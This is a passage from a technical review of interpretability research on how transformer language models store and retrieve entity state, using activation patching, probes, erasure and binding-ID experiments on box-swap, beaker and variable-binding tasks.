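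A map of the layers where patching changes the answer can also have a gap in the middle. Some of the stories that Prakash and colleagues used include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. Patching that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens changed it above layer 31, but neither patch worked in between. They propose that, at those middle layers, the sentence and the later tokens each hold a copy of a marker and the model has to match the two copies, so patching only one side breaks the match. When they patched both sides together, the answer changed from layer 10 onwards with no gap.

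### Keys, values and paths

Replacing a whole vector can show that something in it matters, and patching only a token's keys or only its values can show how. If new keys change the answer, the state at that token helps later tokens find it. If new values change the answer, the token supplies some of the content. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) describes such an experiment on lists with entries like "Entity 06: B", in which each entry gets new keys, new values or both. Changing one entry's keys might make the model look up another entry, and changing its values might make the model report the wrong label from the right entry.

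*Path patching* tests which route the information takes. In an ordinary patch, the change at the full stop spreads to every later token, so it might reach the answer position directly or by way of the "R" in the question. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) works with attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. It gives one head (the sender) its output from the source run, holds all the other heads at their base values, and records what a chosen later component (the receiver) would compute. A final run on the base prompt replaces only the receiver's value with the recorded one. Any effect on the answer must have come through the direct connection between sender and receiver.

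Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalise this to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. The input x then reaches the output by four paths, which we can number separately:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether the path through both layers matters, we set x₃ to its value from the source prompt and leave the other three unchanged. The same method also measures how much a proposed mechanism leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the standard minimal account of how a small model continues a repeated phrase explained only 28.2% of the effect of the heads involved. Adding more paths to the account raised this to 48.6%.

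A simpler way to block a route is to freeze one token's vector at its base values while patching another token. Prakash and colleagues needed to do this because the model copies a character's marker to both the drink and the question. Patching the character changes both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. Freezing the drink's vector means only the question's copy changes, and the model answers with the other drink.

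### Patching part of a vector

The vector at the full stop may encode the operation along some directions and the state along others. *Subspace patching* replaces only the part of the vector that lies along chosen directions. If b is the base vector, s is the source vector and P is the projection onto those directions, the patched vector is

b′ = b + P(s − b)

The directions may come from a probe, in which case the patch tests whether the model reads the directions that the probe reads. But a probe can miss the ones that matter to the model. *Distributed alignment search*, the method of Geiger and colleagues, finds directions by their effect on the answer instead. It learns a rotation Q of the whole vector and replaces the first k coordinates after rotation:

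b′ = Qᵀ[(I − M)Qb + MQs]

M keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and Qᵀ rotates the result back. This is the same as subspace patching with P = QᵀMQ. To train Q, the experimenter runs many interchange interventions and adjusts Q until the patched model gives the predicted answers as often as possible. The model's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

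Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its two hidden units mix the inputs through a 20° rotation, and the network outputs "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8. With the inputs (false, true), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. If the first unit represented the first input, copying its value from a run on (true, true) should change the output to "true". But the copied value is 0.60, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". The network represents the first input along a rotated direction instead, and patching that direction raises the sum to 1.88, which changes the output to "true".

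On a harder task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, the method reached an IIA of 100%. Searching over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%. In a language task, the method also found a perfect match for the relation between two words (whether one implies the other). But a second search could split that part of the vector almost perfectly into one piece for each word, so the network had apparently stored the two words rather than their relation. Similarly, a subspace that seems to hold "R: sock" might hold the swap and the sock separately. The search is also flexible enough to succeed for the wrong reasons, as it did to some extent on very wide untrained networks.

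### Erasure and steering

*Erasure* removes information without supplying a replacement. It tests whether the model needs what a probe detects. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the probe's weights, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

removes everything the probe can see. This is a projection onto the *null space* of the probe, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so *iterative null-space projection* trains another probe, removes its directions too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label.

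In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made this a standard test of whether a model uses a property. They erased grammatical properties from the vectors that feed the output layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any erasure.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT after erasure | BERT after random removal |
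|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for phrase starts did far better than the 59% that guessing would give, but erasing what it found did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest the model may have used this information in an earlier layer. The control is necessary because removing 585 random directions is itself very damaging, as the first row shows. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) uses the same kind of control and adds a strength α, so that h′ = h − αUUᵀh. With α = 1 this is ordinary erasure, and a smaller α removes only part of the signal.

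Erasure is useful when a matching source prompt is hard to write. Tang and colleagues point out that counterfactuals for a removal often describe something impossible, such as removing an object that isn't there. When they erased the *remove tag*, the signal that an object has been taken away, they also checked that the box's other objects stayed in the answer. If the erasure had damaged the model more generally, the answer would probably have lost some of those objects too.

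*Steering* adds a chosen direction to a vector: h′ = h + αv. It tests whether moving along v is enough to make the model behave as if the state were different. A common choice for v is the average vector in prompts with one state minus the average in prompts with another, so the experimenter doesn't need a source run for every base prompt. Oh and Demberg did this with binding IDs in Gemma-9B. In attention heads that look up an object from the answer position, they shifted the queries from one box's marker towards another's. This moved the logits towards the other box's object by 4.25, compared with 0.48 for a random direction of the same length. When they also shifted the keys of the original box and object to match the new query, attention returned almost to where it had been.

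## When is state at a mention token read later?

Interventions have shown in several cases that a model reads information at a mention token and uses it in a later answer. In one case, the information is a beaker's contents after someone has drained it. More often, it is an attribute that the text states once and never changes, or a marker linking that attribute to its entity.

### Drained beakers in BART and T5

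Li and colleagues, whose probe recovered 75.0% of the beakers' final contents from BART, also tested whether the model uses that information. They studied BART and T5. In both models, an *encoder* turns the whole input into vectors, and a *decoder* reads those vectors as it writes the output. The input gave each beaker's starting contents, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix, and the models had learned to write the next instruction. The probe took the average vector of the tokens that describe a beaker at the start of the text and predicted what the beaker held at the end.

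The probe recovered the state of 75.5% of beakers from T5, about as many as from BART. It got every beaker in a story right much less often, in 14.3% of stories with T5 and 7.6% with BART. Assuming that nothing had changed never got a whole story right. On text-adventure games about rooms, keys and chests, the probe recovered the complete state in 53.8% of cases with T5, compared with 9.7% for the no-change baseline. Most of the probe's accuracy seems to come from pretraining on ordinary text. The probe recovered 74.1% of beakers from a pretrained T5 with no training on beaker stories, and 62.8% from a network trained only on beaker stories, about the same as assuming no change.

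Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token of the opening description to find where the state was. Probes did best on tokens in the description of the beaker in question, particularly its colour word. Probes on another beaker's description scored barely above the 32.4% achieved by always guessing the most common final state. In the games, the state was less localised, and probing the mention of an unrelated object instead lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points.

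For the intervention, they wrote pairs of stories with the same opening. One story ended by emptying the first beaker, and the other by emptying the second. They encoded both stories and, in the first, replaced the vectors for the second beaker's opening description with the vectors for the same words in the second story. No sentence in the first story empties the second beaker. If the decoder reads the second beaker's state from its opening description, it should now treat both beakers as empty and write no instruction that drains, pours from or mixes either of them.

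| Vectors given to the decoder | T5: instructions that fit two empty beakers | BART |
|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 37.9% | 20.4% |
| Second beaker drained | 29.1% | 16.1% |
| First beaker drained, second beaker's description replaced | 75.4% | 57.7% |

The first two rows are well above zero, presumably because many instructions involve neither beaker. The hypothesis predicts the rise in the last row, although more than 40% of BART's instructions still don't fit.

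The result does not establish exactly what the description's vectors encode. They might encode that the second beaker is empty, or they might encode its starting volume and the amount drained, leaving the decoder to do the subtraction. Either way, the encoder finishes before the decoder writes anything, so it encoded this information without access to the instruction that depends on it.

In an encoder, every token can attend to every other token, so the tokens that describe the second beaker at the start of the text can carry information about the draining at the end. In a decoder-only model, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the new state can only be stored at the drain instruction or later. The beaker result therefore shows that a transformer can compute something about a change in advance and read it back, but it gives little evidence about the mention tokens in the opening of a boxes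 story.

### Binding IDs

Research on mention tokens in decoder-only models has mostly used texts in which nothing changes, so the model only has to work out which attribute belongs to which entity. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this with binding IDs and tested the idea mainly on LLaMA-30B.

In their main task, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. The model has to find "Thailand" and recall that its capital is Bangkok. The hypothesis is that the vector at the k-th country is a sum:

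Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the marker for the k-th pair. The vectors at the people's names have the same form, with a matching marker. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose marker matches his.

In one test, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France" with those from a prompt with a different first country, say Italy. They froze the later tokens of the story, so the change could affect the answer only through that mention. The model then gave a high probability to Italy's capital when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. The mention token therefore supplies the attribute. This test doesn't reveal the marker, because the new country was also first in its own prompt.

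Another test checked whether the model simply pairs names with countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA adds position information only when attention compares two tokens, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its vector. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person the question was about.

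In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt changed the markers themselves. They estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the two markers without changing the countries. They did the same with the people. The scores below are the share of answers that still match the original text, corrected for the probability the model assigns to each answer in general.

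| Markers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Each exchange alone reverses the answers, and doing both restores them (last row), so the exchanges are not simply damaging the model. Random vectors of the same length left at least 97% of answers correct.

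The same markers also work in other tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the markers with those from another task. Accuracy was 80% with markers from sentences about the fruit people like and 71% with markers from sentences about coloured shapes. Random markers gave 31%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where the prompt listed "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review and the model had to answer with the right letter. Copying only the vectors for "ative" (the end of "Negative") and the following space from a prompt with the letters swapped was nearly enough to change the answer to the other letter. "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and should carry the same binding ID, so binding IDs can't explain this, and the vectors must have carried the letter itself.

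This is closer to what "R: sock" at a single token would look like, since the pairing itself is stored and needs no second lookup. But here too the text states the pairing, and the model, a version of LLaMA-13B trained to follow instructions, only has to keep it.

### Pointers and payloads

A marker is useful only if the model can get from it to an answer. Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B does this and called the pattern a *lookback*. An earlier token holds both a *payload*, the information to fetch, and an *address*. A later token holds a *pointer*. The address and the pointer are copies of the same marker, so the later token attends to the earlier one and retrieves the payload.

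In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The markers record whether something is the first or second of its kind, and the model uses them in two lookbacks:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens "Carla" and "cup" in the story carry the markers "second character" and "second object".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries copies of both markers as an address. Its payload at this stage is a third marker, "second drink".
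3. The names in the question pick up the markers for Carla and the cup too, and by layer 34 these have reached the last token. They act as a pointer, which matches the address at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token carries "second drink", which is now a pointer itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, this pointer leads back to "coffee" again, and this time the payload is the word.

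So the model reads the same mention token twice, first for a marker and then for the word. The evidence for step 4 is the earlier finding that patching the last token could make the model answer "beer", which was not the answer to either prompt.

The evidence for step 2 comes from a source prompt that reverses the order of the two story sentences, so "coffee" is the first drink and carries the markers for the first character and object. Prakash and colleagues copied the vector at each drink in this prompt to the same drink in the base story, which changed the markers but not the words. The model then answered "beer" instead of "coffee", most reliably when they copied the vectors in layers 33 to 38.

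The distinction between pointer and payload also affects what a probe can find. Between layers 34 and 52, the last token carries a marker that is enough to determine the answer. But a probe trained to detect the word "coffee" there might well fail, even though the model has already read information from the story.

Each experiment used 80 pairs of prompts, all of which the model answered correctly without a patch. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. Prakash and colleagues also found signs of the same steps in a more natural set of stories, but the markers there lay along substantially different directions. Feng and Steinhardt, by contrast, moved markers from one task to another. Models may use the same method for binding across tasks without always using the same markers.

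### Longer lists need more than order

A marker such as "second drink" works well with two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that order alone was not enough with lists of up to 20 pairs. They tested nine models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and distinguished three kinds of information that a model might use at the last token to find an answer.

In their example, the base prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, in that order, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from the source run into the base run at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

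| What the last token carries | Value copied from the source | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's place in the list (*positional*) | second | jam |
| The name in the question (*lexical*) | Ann | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer's token (*reflexive*) | "pie" | pie |
| None of these | none | tea |

With 20 groups in the list, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on place for the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, place explained only about 20% of its answers. Many of the other answers were near neighbours of the item that place would predict, so the model seems to encode the middle positions only roughly. It compensated by using the name and the direct pointer, which are more precise.

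The direct pointer is needed because of word order. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim" given "tea". It can't have stored "tea" at "Tim", because "Tim" comes first. Instead, it stores a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea", and the "tea" in the question retrieves that pointer. The information stored at a mention token therefore depends partly on whether the word paired with it came before or after it.

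To distinguish this pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source prompts whose answer (such as "cod") did not occur in the base prompt. Patching the last token before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer's target was not in the base prompt. Patching one layer later did, because by then the vector encoded the word itself.

They also built a simple formula that adds up the three influences. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the patched model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version based on place alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the items as equally likely (0.5).

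These patches were at the last token, but similar patches at the mention tokens worked nearly as well. In Gemma-2-2B, the mention tokens held usable information about place and name in layers 12 to 19, and the direct pointer in layers 6 to 12. When the answer came first in its pair, the model needed the direct pointer. Blocking attention in layers 8 to 12 from the item in the question to its earlier mention and the token after that mention cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, accuracy was still 90% even with attention blocked from the item in the question to every item in the list at all layers, because the last token could search for the name directly.

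The importance of place is consistent with the finding that moving tokens has little effect. Feng and Steinhardt changed a token's apparent position after the model had computed its vector, so any marker for "second" already in that vector would have remained.

### How long a mention token stays in use

Patching a mention token stops having an effect once later tokens have finished reading it. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured this in four models, using short prompts such as "The capital of France is". The source prompt named a different country, such as Japan, and the patch was applied to either the country's token or the last token. The 83 prompt pairs also covered past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols.

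In early and middle layers, patching the entity's token gave the source prompt's answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while patching the last token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the figures were 2% to 4% for the entity's token and 88% to 97% for the last token. The depth at which the last token took over varied considerably between models:

| Model | Number of layers | Layer at which the last token takes over |
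|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 18–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 20–22 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 24–26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 32 |

Agarwal concludes that information about the entity is available from the earliest layers and reaches the last token only in late layers. This is right for the country's identity, but patching an early layer does little more than replace the word "France", so a successful patch doesn't show that the token already encodes "Paris".

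The last token also encodes which kind of fact to look up well before it encodes the answer. If the source prompt is about the language of France, patching the last token in the middle layers makes the model answer "French" instead of "Paris". With a source prompt about the language of Japan, the answer at those layers is still usually "French", so the patch transfers the request for a language rather than a particular answer. By Agarwal's main threshold, information about the kind of fact requested takes effect 10 to 16 layers before information about the entity does.

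These prompts test facts the model learned in training, so they provide no evidence about contents described in a story. The timing may well differ for boxes.

### Values that travel along a chain

In all the decoder-only cases so far, the text states the attribute that the model reads. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied values that the model has to derive. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a number or to another variable's value, and the last line asks for one variable's value. For example, a program might include the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, then ask for z. The trained model answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

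The source program differs only in the first number of the chain. Every token in "q = b" is the same in both programs, so any difference between the vectors there must come from that number. Patching the vector at "b" in this line could still make the network answer with the new number, so that vector carried the value of q.

In programs that required several steps, the value moved along the chain of assignments through successive layers. Patching worked at the "8" around layer 6, at the next assignment around layers 7 and 8, and at the variable in the question by layer 10. Wu and colleagues also identified attention heads that copied the value. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, so the network seems to represent the value in a similar way at each.

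All the assignments come before the question, so the network must have derived the value of q before the question determined whether that value was needed. In this eager computation, the network stores each result at its own line, where later tokens read it.

The vector at the end of an assignment seems to hold both a number and the variable name used to find it. Wu and colleagues located 10 directions for the number and 26 for the name. Patching only the number's directions succeeded in 92.17% of cases, and patching only the name's succeeded in 87.08%. The number and name resemble the payload and address that Prakash and colleagues found.

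However, the network doesn't always work this way. Early in training it learned to answer with the number on the first line, which is often right in these programs, and it still does this in some cases. When the answer to a multi-step program is on the first line, the trained network copies it almost immediately to the last token, without using a chain. In programs with four steps, patching also stopped having an effect after the second assignment, although the network still answered correctly. Wu and colleagues haven't fully explained how it does so.

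### A complete read path

In most models, researchers can locate a reading step by its effects but can't trace every connection involved. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made tracing easier by training small transformers on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

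One of their tasks tests whether the model keeps track of a variable's type. The code first defines a variable called "current" as either a set or a string. When the name appears again later, the next token should be ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string. The model does this with two attention heads:

1. The first head copies the name "current" to the token "set()", where the code defines the variable.
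2. At the later "current", the second head searches for a token that carries this name, finds "set()", and copies its type to the last token.

This is the lexical route that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, in which the entity's name is stored with its attribute so that the attribute can be looked up by name. Across both heads, the circuit uses four channels to match tokens and three to carry content.

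Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were complete enough by fixing every activation outside a circuit at its average value. The model still reached their target accuracy on the task. Removing only the circuit severely impaired the model. Together, these tests are better evidence than a single patch, although the models are far smaller than those in the other studies and the tasks are very simple.

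In another of their circuits, the model computes a state at every token without reading it from earlier ones. The circuit closes a list with the right number of brackets, which depends on how deeply the list is nested. One attention head computes the nesting depth at each token by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far. A second head uses the depth in its query, which comes from the current token, so the model chooses how to close the list using the depth at the last token. A probe could presumably find the depth at earlier tokens too, but the circuit doesn't use those copies to produce the answer.

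### Why this doesn't settle how models handle a swap

If, after the swap, a decoder-only model looks up R in the opening description of the boxes by its marker, place or name, it would still get "rabbit", which is no longer correct.

To answer "sock", the model also needs something from the swap sentence, which could be a new pairing or only a record of the swap. Evidence that models read attributes and markers at mention tokens therefore fits both the eager and the lazy hypothesis. A lazy model depends on such reading even more, because it has the pairings only in the opening description.

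The experiment with chains of assignments comes closer to showing that a decoder-only model stores a new state, since the network derives a value and later tokens read it. But that network was trained only on these programs, and the experiment follows a value as it passes from one variable to another. It doesn't test whether a model trained on ordinary text replaces an entity's old state with a new one.

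## Is a changed state stored at the update or worked out at the question?

Two groups studied this in 2026, using models trained on ordinary text and code. Tang and colleagues relied mostly on probes and the full boxes task, while Oh and Demberg patched activations in prompts with a swap. Both concluded that the models don't work out the new state until the question appears. The evidence favors that conclusion but doesn't rule out some kinds of storage at the update.

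### Probing for every box at once

Tang and colleagues looked for a record of what every box contained at the last token of prompts ending in "Box 1 contains the". They used three probes for each object at each layer. The first predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, if any. The second predicted only whether the object was in the box being asked about, and the third predicted whether the text mentioned the object.

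For objects mentioned in the text, the all-boxes probes for CodeLlama-13B stayed below 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% for random guessing. The queried-box probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mention probes were also accurate, so the last token encodes objects from other boxes, but apparently not which box each object is in. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

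The contrast is smaller than it looks from these numbers. Accuracy overstates how well the queried-box probes do, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes, and the probes' recall and precision were only around 60%. The all-boxes score is also about what a probe would get if it could decode only the contents of the queried box. If the seven boxes hold equal numbers of objects, a probe that recognises the objects in the queried box and guesses among the other six boxes for the rest will be right 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/6) of the time, or 29%.

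So the last token seems to encode the contents of one box. Both the lazy hypothesis and most versions of the eager one predict this. A model that had stored the new contents of every box at the update tokens would still not need to copy all of them to the last token when the question is about Box 1. The full stop after the last operation is a better place to look for a complete record. Tang and colleagues also probed there, but they report only that probes at "the" did best.

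Another set of probes tested whether the model applies the operations one by one at the last token. If it does, and Box 1 starts with the peach, then gains the watch, then the apple, the last token should encode "peach" at an early layer, "peach, watch" somewhat later, and all three objects later still. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each earlier state and scored them on prompts that the model answered correctly. The probes for earlier states did not peak in earlier layers. Their accuracy rose at about the same layers as that of the final-state probes but was lower, as expected if they were detecting the final state, which overlaps with the earlier ones.

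This is good evidence against step-by-step simulation at the last token. But such simulation is a lazy method, since it starts only at the question. An eager model that fetched a finished result from an update token would also show no earlier states at the last token. Telling the hypotheses apart requires looking at the update tokens.

### The update phrases

Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers, but despite their high accuracy, the probes had low recall and precision. The probes for Llama-3.1-70B had higher recall, 51%, but equally low precision. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers a box's contents only after the question. But they probed only the last layer, whose output isn't available to later tokens.

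Another result in the paper suggests that such a probe can miss information the model uses. The same kind of probe did equally badly at the box number in the question, with a recall of 36% and a precision of 9%. Yet when Tang and colleagues traced the model's attention heads with path patching, they found heads at this token, in the middle layers, that fetch the position of an object in the box and pass it on. The model therefore uses information about the box's contents there. The last-layer probe may miss this information because it has faded by then, or because it is a pointer to an object rather than the object's name. The probe could miss a state stored at an update phrase for either reason.

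CodeLlama-13B is also a weak subject for this test because it is bad at the task. Without examples in the prompt, it named the exact contents of non-empty boxes at most 28.5% of the time, whatever the number of operations on the box. Llama-3.1-70B was right between 26% and 56% of the time on all boxes, and between 57% and 91% with two worked examples in the prompt. The probing experiments used prompts without examples. It is not surprising that probes can't find the correct contents stored anywhere in a model that usually gets them wrong.

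Two experiments in the appendices come closer to filling the gap. In one, probes at the box number in every phrase predicted whether each object was in a given box, had left it, or had never been there. If a model kept a running record, a probe at the "2" in "Remove the banana from Box 2" should still detect that an earlier phrase removed the apple from Box 1. Tang and colleagues trained these probes on the middle layers as well. The probes' accuracy, averaged over all pairs of boxes and objects mentioned so far, was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

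This is the paper's best evidence against a running record, but it has two weaknesses. First, the probes also did much worse on the pair in the *current* phrase, which separately trained probes can easily read from the same vectors. Some of the failure must therefore come from how the probes learned rather than from information missing from the vectors. Second, averaging over every pair tests for a complete record, so a box number that encoded only the updated contents of its own box could still score badly.

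The other experiment patched removal phrases in CodeLlama-13B. The source prompt removed the first object in the list, and the base prompt removed a later one. If the phrase carries "the first object is gone", or a resulting state such as "the second object remains", the patched model should name the object that the base prompt had removed. It did so only about 15% of the time, even when the entire phrase was patched. So removal phrases don't seem to mainly convey positions, either in an operation or in a new state. The experiment doesn't test for stored object names.

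The path patching also gives some idea of what CodeLlama-13B does instead. For example, a box might start with the peach and later get the watch. Heads in early layers attach each object's position in the list to the box number in the same phrase. When the question names the box, other heads attend back to the earlier mentions of that number and collect the positions, and heads at the last token use them to find the objects. The process is much the same for the peach in the opening description and the watch in the "Put" phrase, although the early steps use largely different heads. It does not require a merged list of "peach, watch" at the "Put" phrase.

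CodeLlama-13B's mistakes fit this account. On prompts with one added object, it gave the full contents only about 19% of the time. It often named everything from the opening description or everything from the "Put" phrase, but rarely both. A model that looks up each phrase separately would be more likely to make this mistake than one that reads from a merged list.

### Following a swap through the prompt

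Oh and Demberg studied the running example's swap, which names no object. R starts with the rabbit and S with the sock, and the question after the swap is what R contains.

They traced three pieces of information through Gemma-2-9B by patching one token and one layer at a time: the box the question is about (R), the box R trades with (S), and the object that is the answer (the sock). Each piece needed its own pairs of prompts that differed only in that piece.

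Information about the sock moved directly from the opening description to the colon after "Answer". Patching affected the answer at the word "sock" and then, in later layers, at the colon, but not in the swap sentence. For the two boxes, patching their first mentions had little effect, but patching the swap sentence changed the answer, and the effect then moved through the question to the colon. So the model does use the swap tokens. It apparently gets the exchange of R and S from them and the object from the opening description.

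Oh and Demberg argue that in an eager model, information about the sock would have passed through an updated representation of R. This is true if the model stores the word itself, but if it stores a pointer such as "R: second object", the information would still take the same direct route. Wu and Shomali's experiment has the same limitation.

Oh and Demberg also compared patching the full stop after the swap with patching the colon. Patching the full stop mainly affected one box, the one the original question was about. Patching the colon affected all three boxes, and more strongly. They conclude that the model has information about the swap before the question, but resolves the swap mainly during retrieval.

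The comparison favours the colon because it comes after the question. In late layers, the colon's vector encodes the answer whether the model is eager or lazy, so a strong effect there supports neither hypothesis. The weak effect at the full stop is evidence against the model storing a complete record of the new state in that one token, but the record could still be spread over the other swap tokens. The results were similar with five boxes and an extra swap as a distractor.

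On this evidence, the swap sentence seems to contribute an operation rather than a finished state. The model needs the sentence, but information about the sock doesn't pass through it, and no token there has been found to hold the contents of all the boxes. The remaining way the model could update the state at the swap is by storing new pointers there. Patching all the swap tokens from the reordered source prompts described earlier would test this.

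### How the model finds the sock

Oh and Demberg then searched for the attention heads responsible. Working backwards from the answer, they repeatedly picked the heads that most reduced the probability of the correct object when patched, and discarded those that contributed almost nothing. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 38 of the 672 heads. When they replaced the output of each of the remaining 634 heads with its average, the model still ranked the correct object first among the candidates in 89% of new prompts, compared with 100% for the full model. When they kept random sets of 38 heads instead, the figure was 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

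The circuit gets most answers right, but the correct object's average lead over its competitors fell from 8.87 logits to 2.76, so other heads must normally help.

Oh and Demberg sort the 38 heads by function. One head picks up information about the swap, and nine use it to redirect the search from one box to the other. Another 17 heads, which they call dereferencers, turn the result into a place to look, and the last 11 retrieve the object. They also looked for a fifth group, heads that tie each box to its object in the opening description, but none remained after pruning in Gemma-2-9B, perhaps because the residual stream already contained what such heads provide.

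To check what the dereferencers do, Oh and Demberg copied only their attention patterns at the colon, which determine how much each earlier token contributes, from a source prompt into the base prompt. In the source prompt, S came before R in the opening description, so the answer was the first object in the list. If these heads select a location, the copied patterns should shift the model's answer toward the first object in the *base* prompt, the rabbit, and the logit for "rabbit" did rise by 6.79. In a control where the source prompt had the boxes in the usual order but an egg as the answer, the logit for "egg" rose by only 0.26, so the patterns carried a location and not an object.

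This shows that Gemma-2-9B answers by selecting a place in the opening description, but not when it works out which place to select. At the colon, after reading the question, the model might work this out from the swap, or it might retrieve a pointer that it had updated earlier.

Oh and Demberg next tested whether the dereferencers select that place by matching binding IDs. In one half of the experiment, described earlier, they steered the queries. In the other half, they left the queries alone and swapped the markers in the keys of the opening description. Swapping them at the objects moved the logits by 4.35, about as much as steering the queries had. Swapping them at the box names moved attention nearly as much but the logits by only 0.04, so attention to a box name has little direct influence on the answer. Shifting the queries and keys together restored attention almost completely, but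 the logits remained shifted toward the wrong object by 1.57, over three times the effect of a random direction.

They repeated these experiments on three other models. The last three columns of the table give the change in the log of the ratio of attention on the other box's tokens to attention on the original box's. A positive number means attention moved towards the other box.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, circuit | Queries shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted |
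|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

A small circuit recovers most of the performance in all four. In the Llama models, however, shifting the queries hardly redirects attention, while shifting the keys redirects it even when the queries shift with them. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma models match queries to keys, while Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys.

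Two models per family provide limited evidence for this. The shifts in Gemma-3-12B are only a seventh to a tenth the size of those in Gemma-2-9B, so the clear case of matching comes from a single model. The method also assumes that a marker is a direction that averaging can find, so it would understate a marker encoded nonlinearly, as Oh and Demberg acknowledge. Llama-3.2-3B often fails at the task, but restricting the analysis to prompts it answers correctly made almost no difference.

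### Models that combine updates as they go

Transformers can learn to work out more of the state at each update than this. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on sequences of 100 permutations. Each permutation rearranges three or five objects, and the model has to output the current order after each one. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model.

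Their main tool was *prefix patching*. They took two sequences that differed only in the first permutation, and therefore in the final order. They ran the model on one and, at a single layer, replaced the vectors of the first t tokens with those from the other. If the final answer switched, the influence of the first permutation was still somewhere in those t tokens. The shortest prefix that switched the answer therefore showed how far along the sequence this influence had moved by that layer.

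Different algorithms predict different distances. A *sequential* algorithm applies the second permutation to the result of the first, then the third to that result, and so on, with one layer per step. A *parallel* algorithm computes the final order from all the permutations at once, in a fixed number of layers. An *associative* algorithm combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. This works because the grouping makes no difference to the result: a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). For a sequence of eight permutations, the shortest prefix that switches the answer would be:

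| After layer | Sequential | Parallel (finishing in layer 2) | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the input) | 1 token | 1 token | 1 token |
| 1 | 2 tokens | 1 token | 2 tokens |
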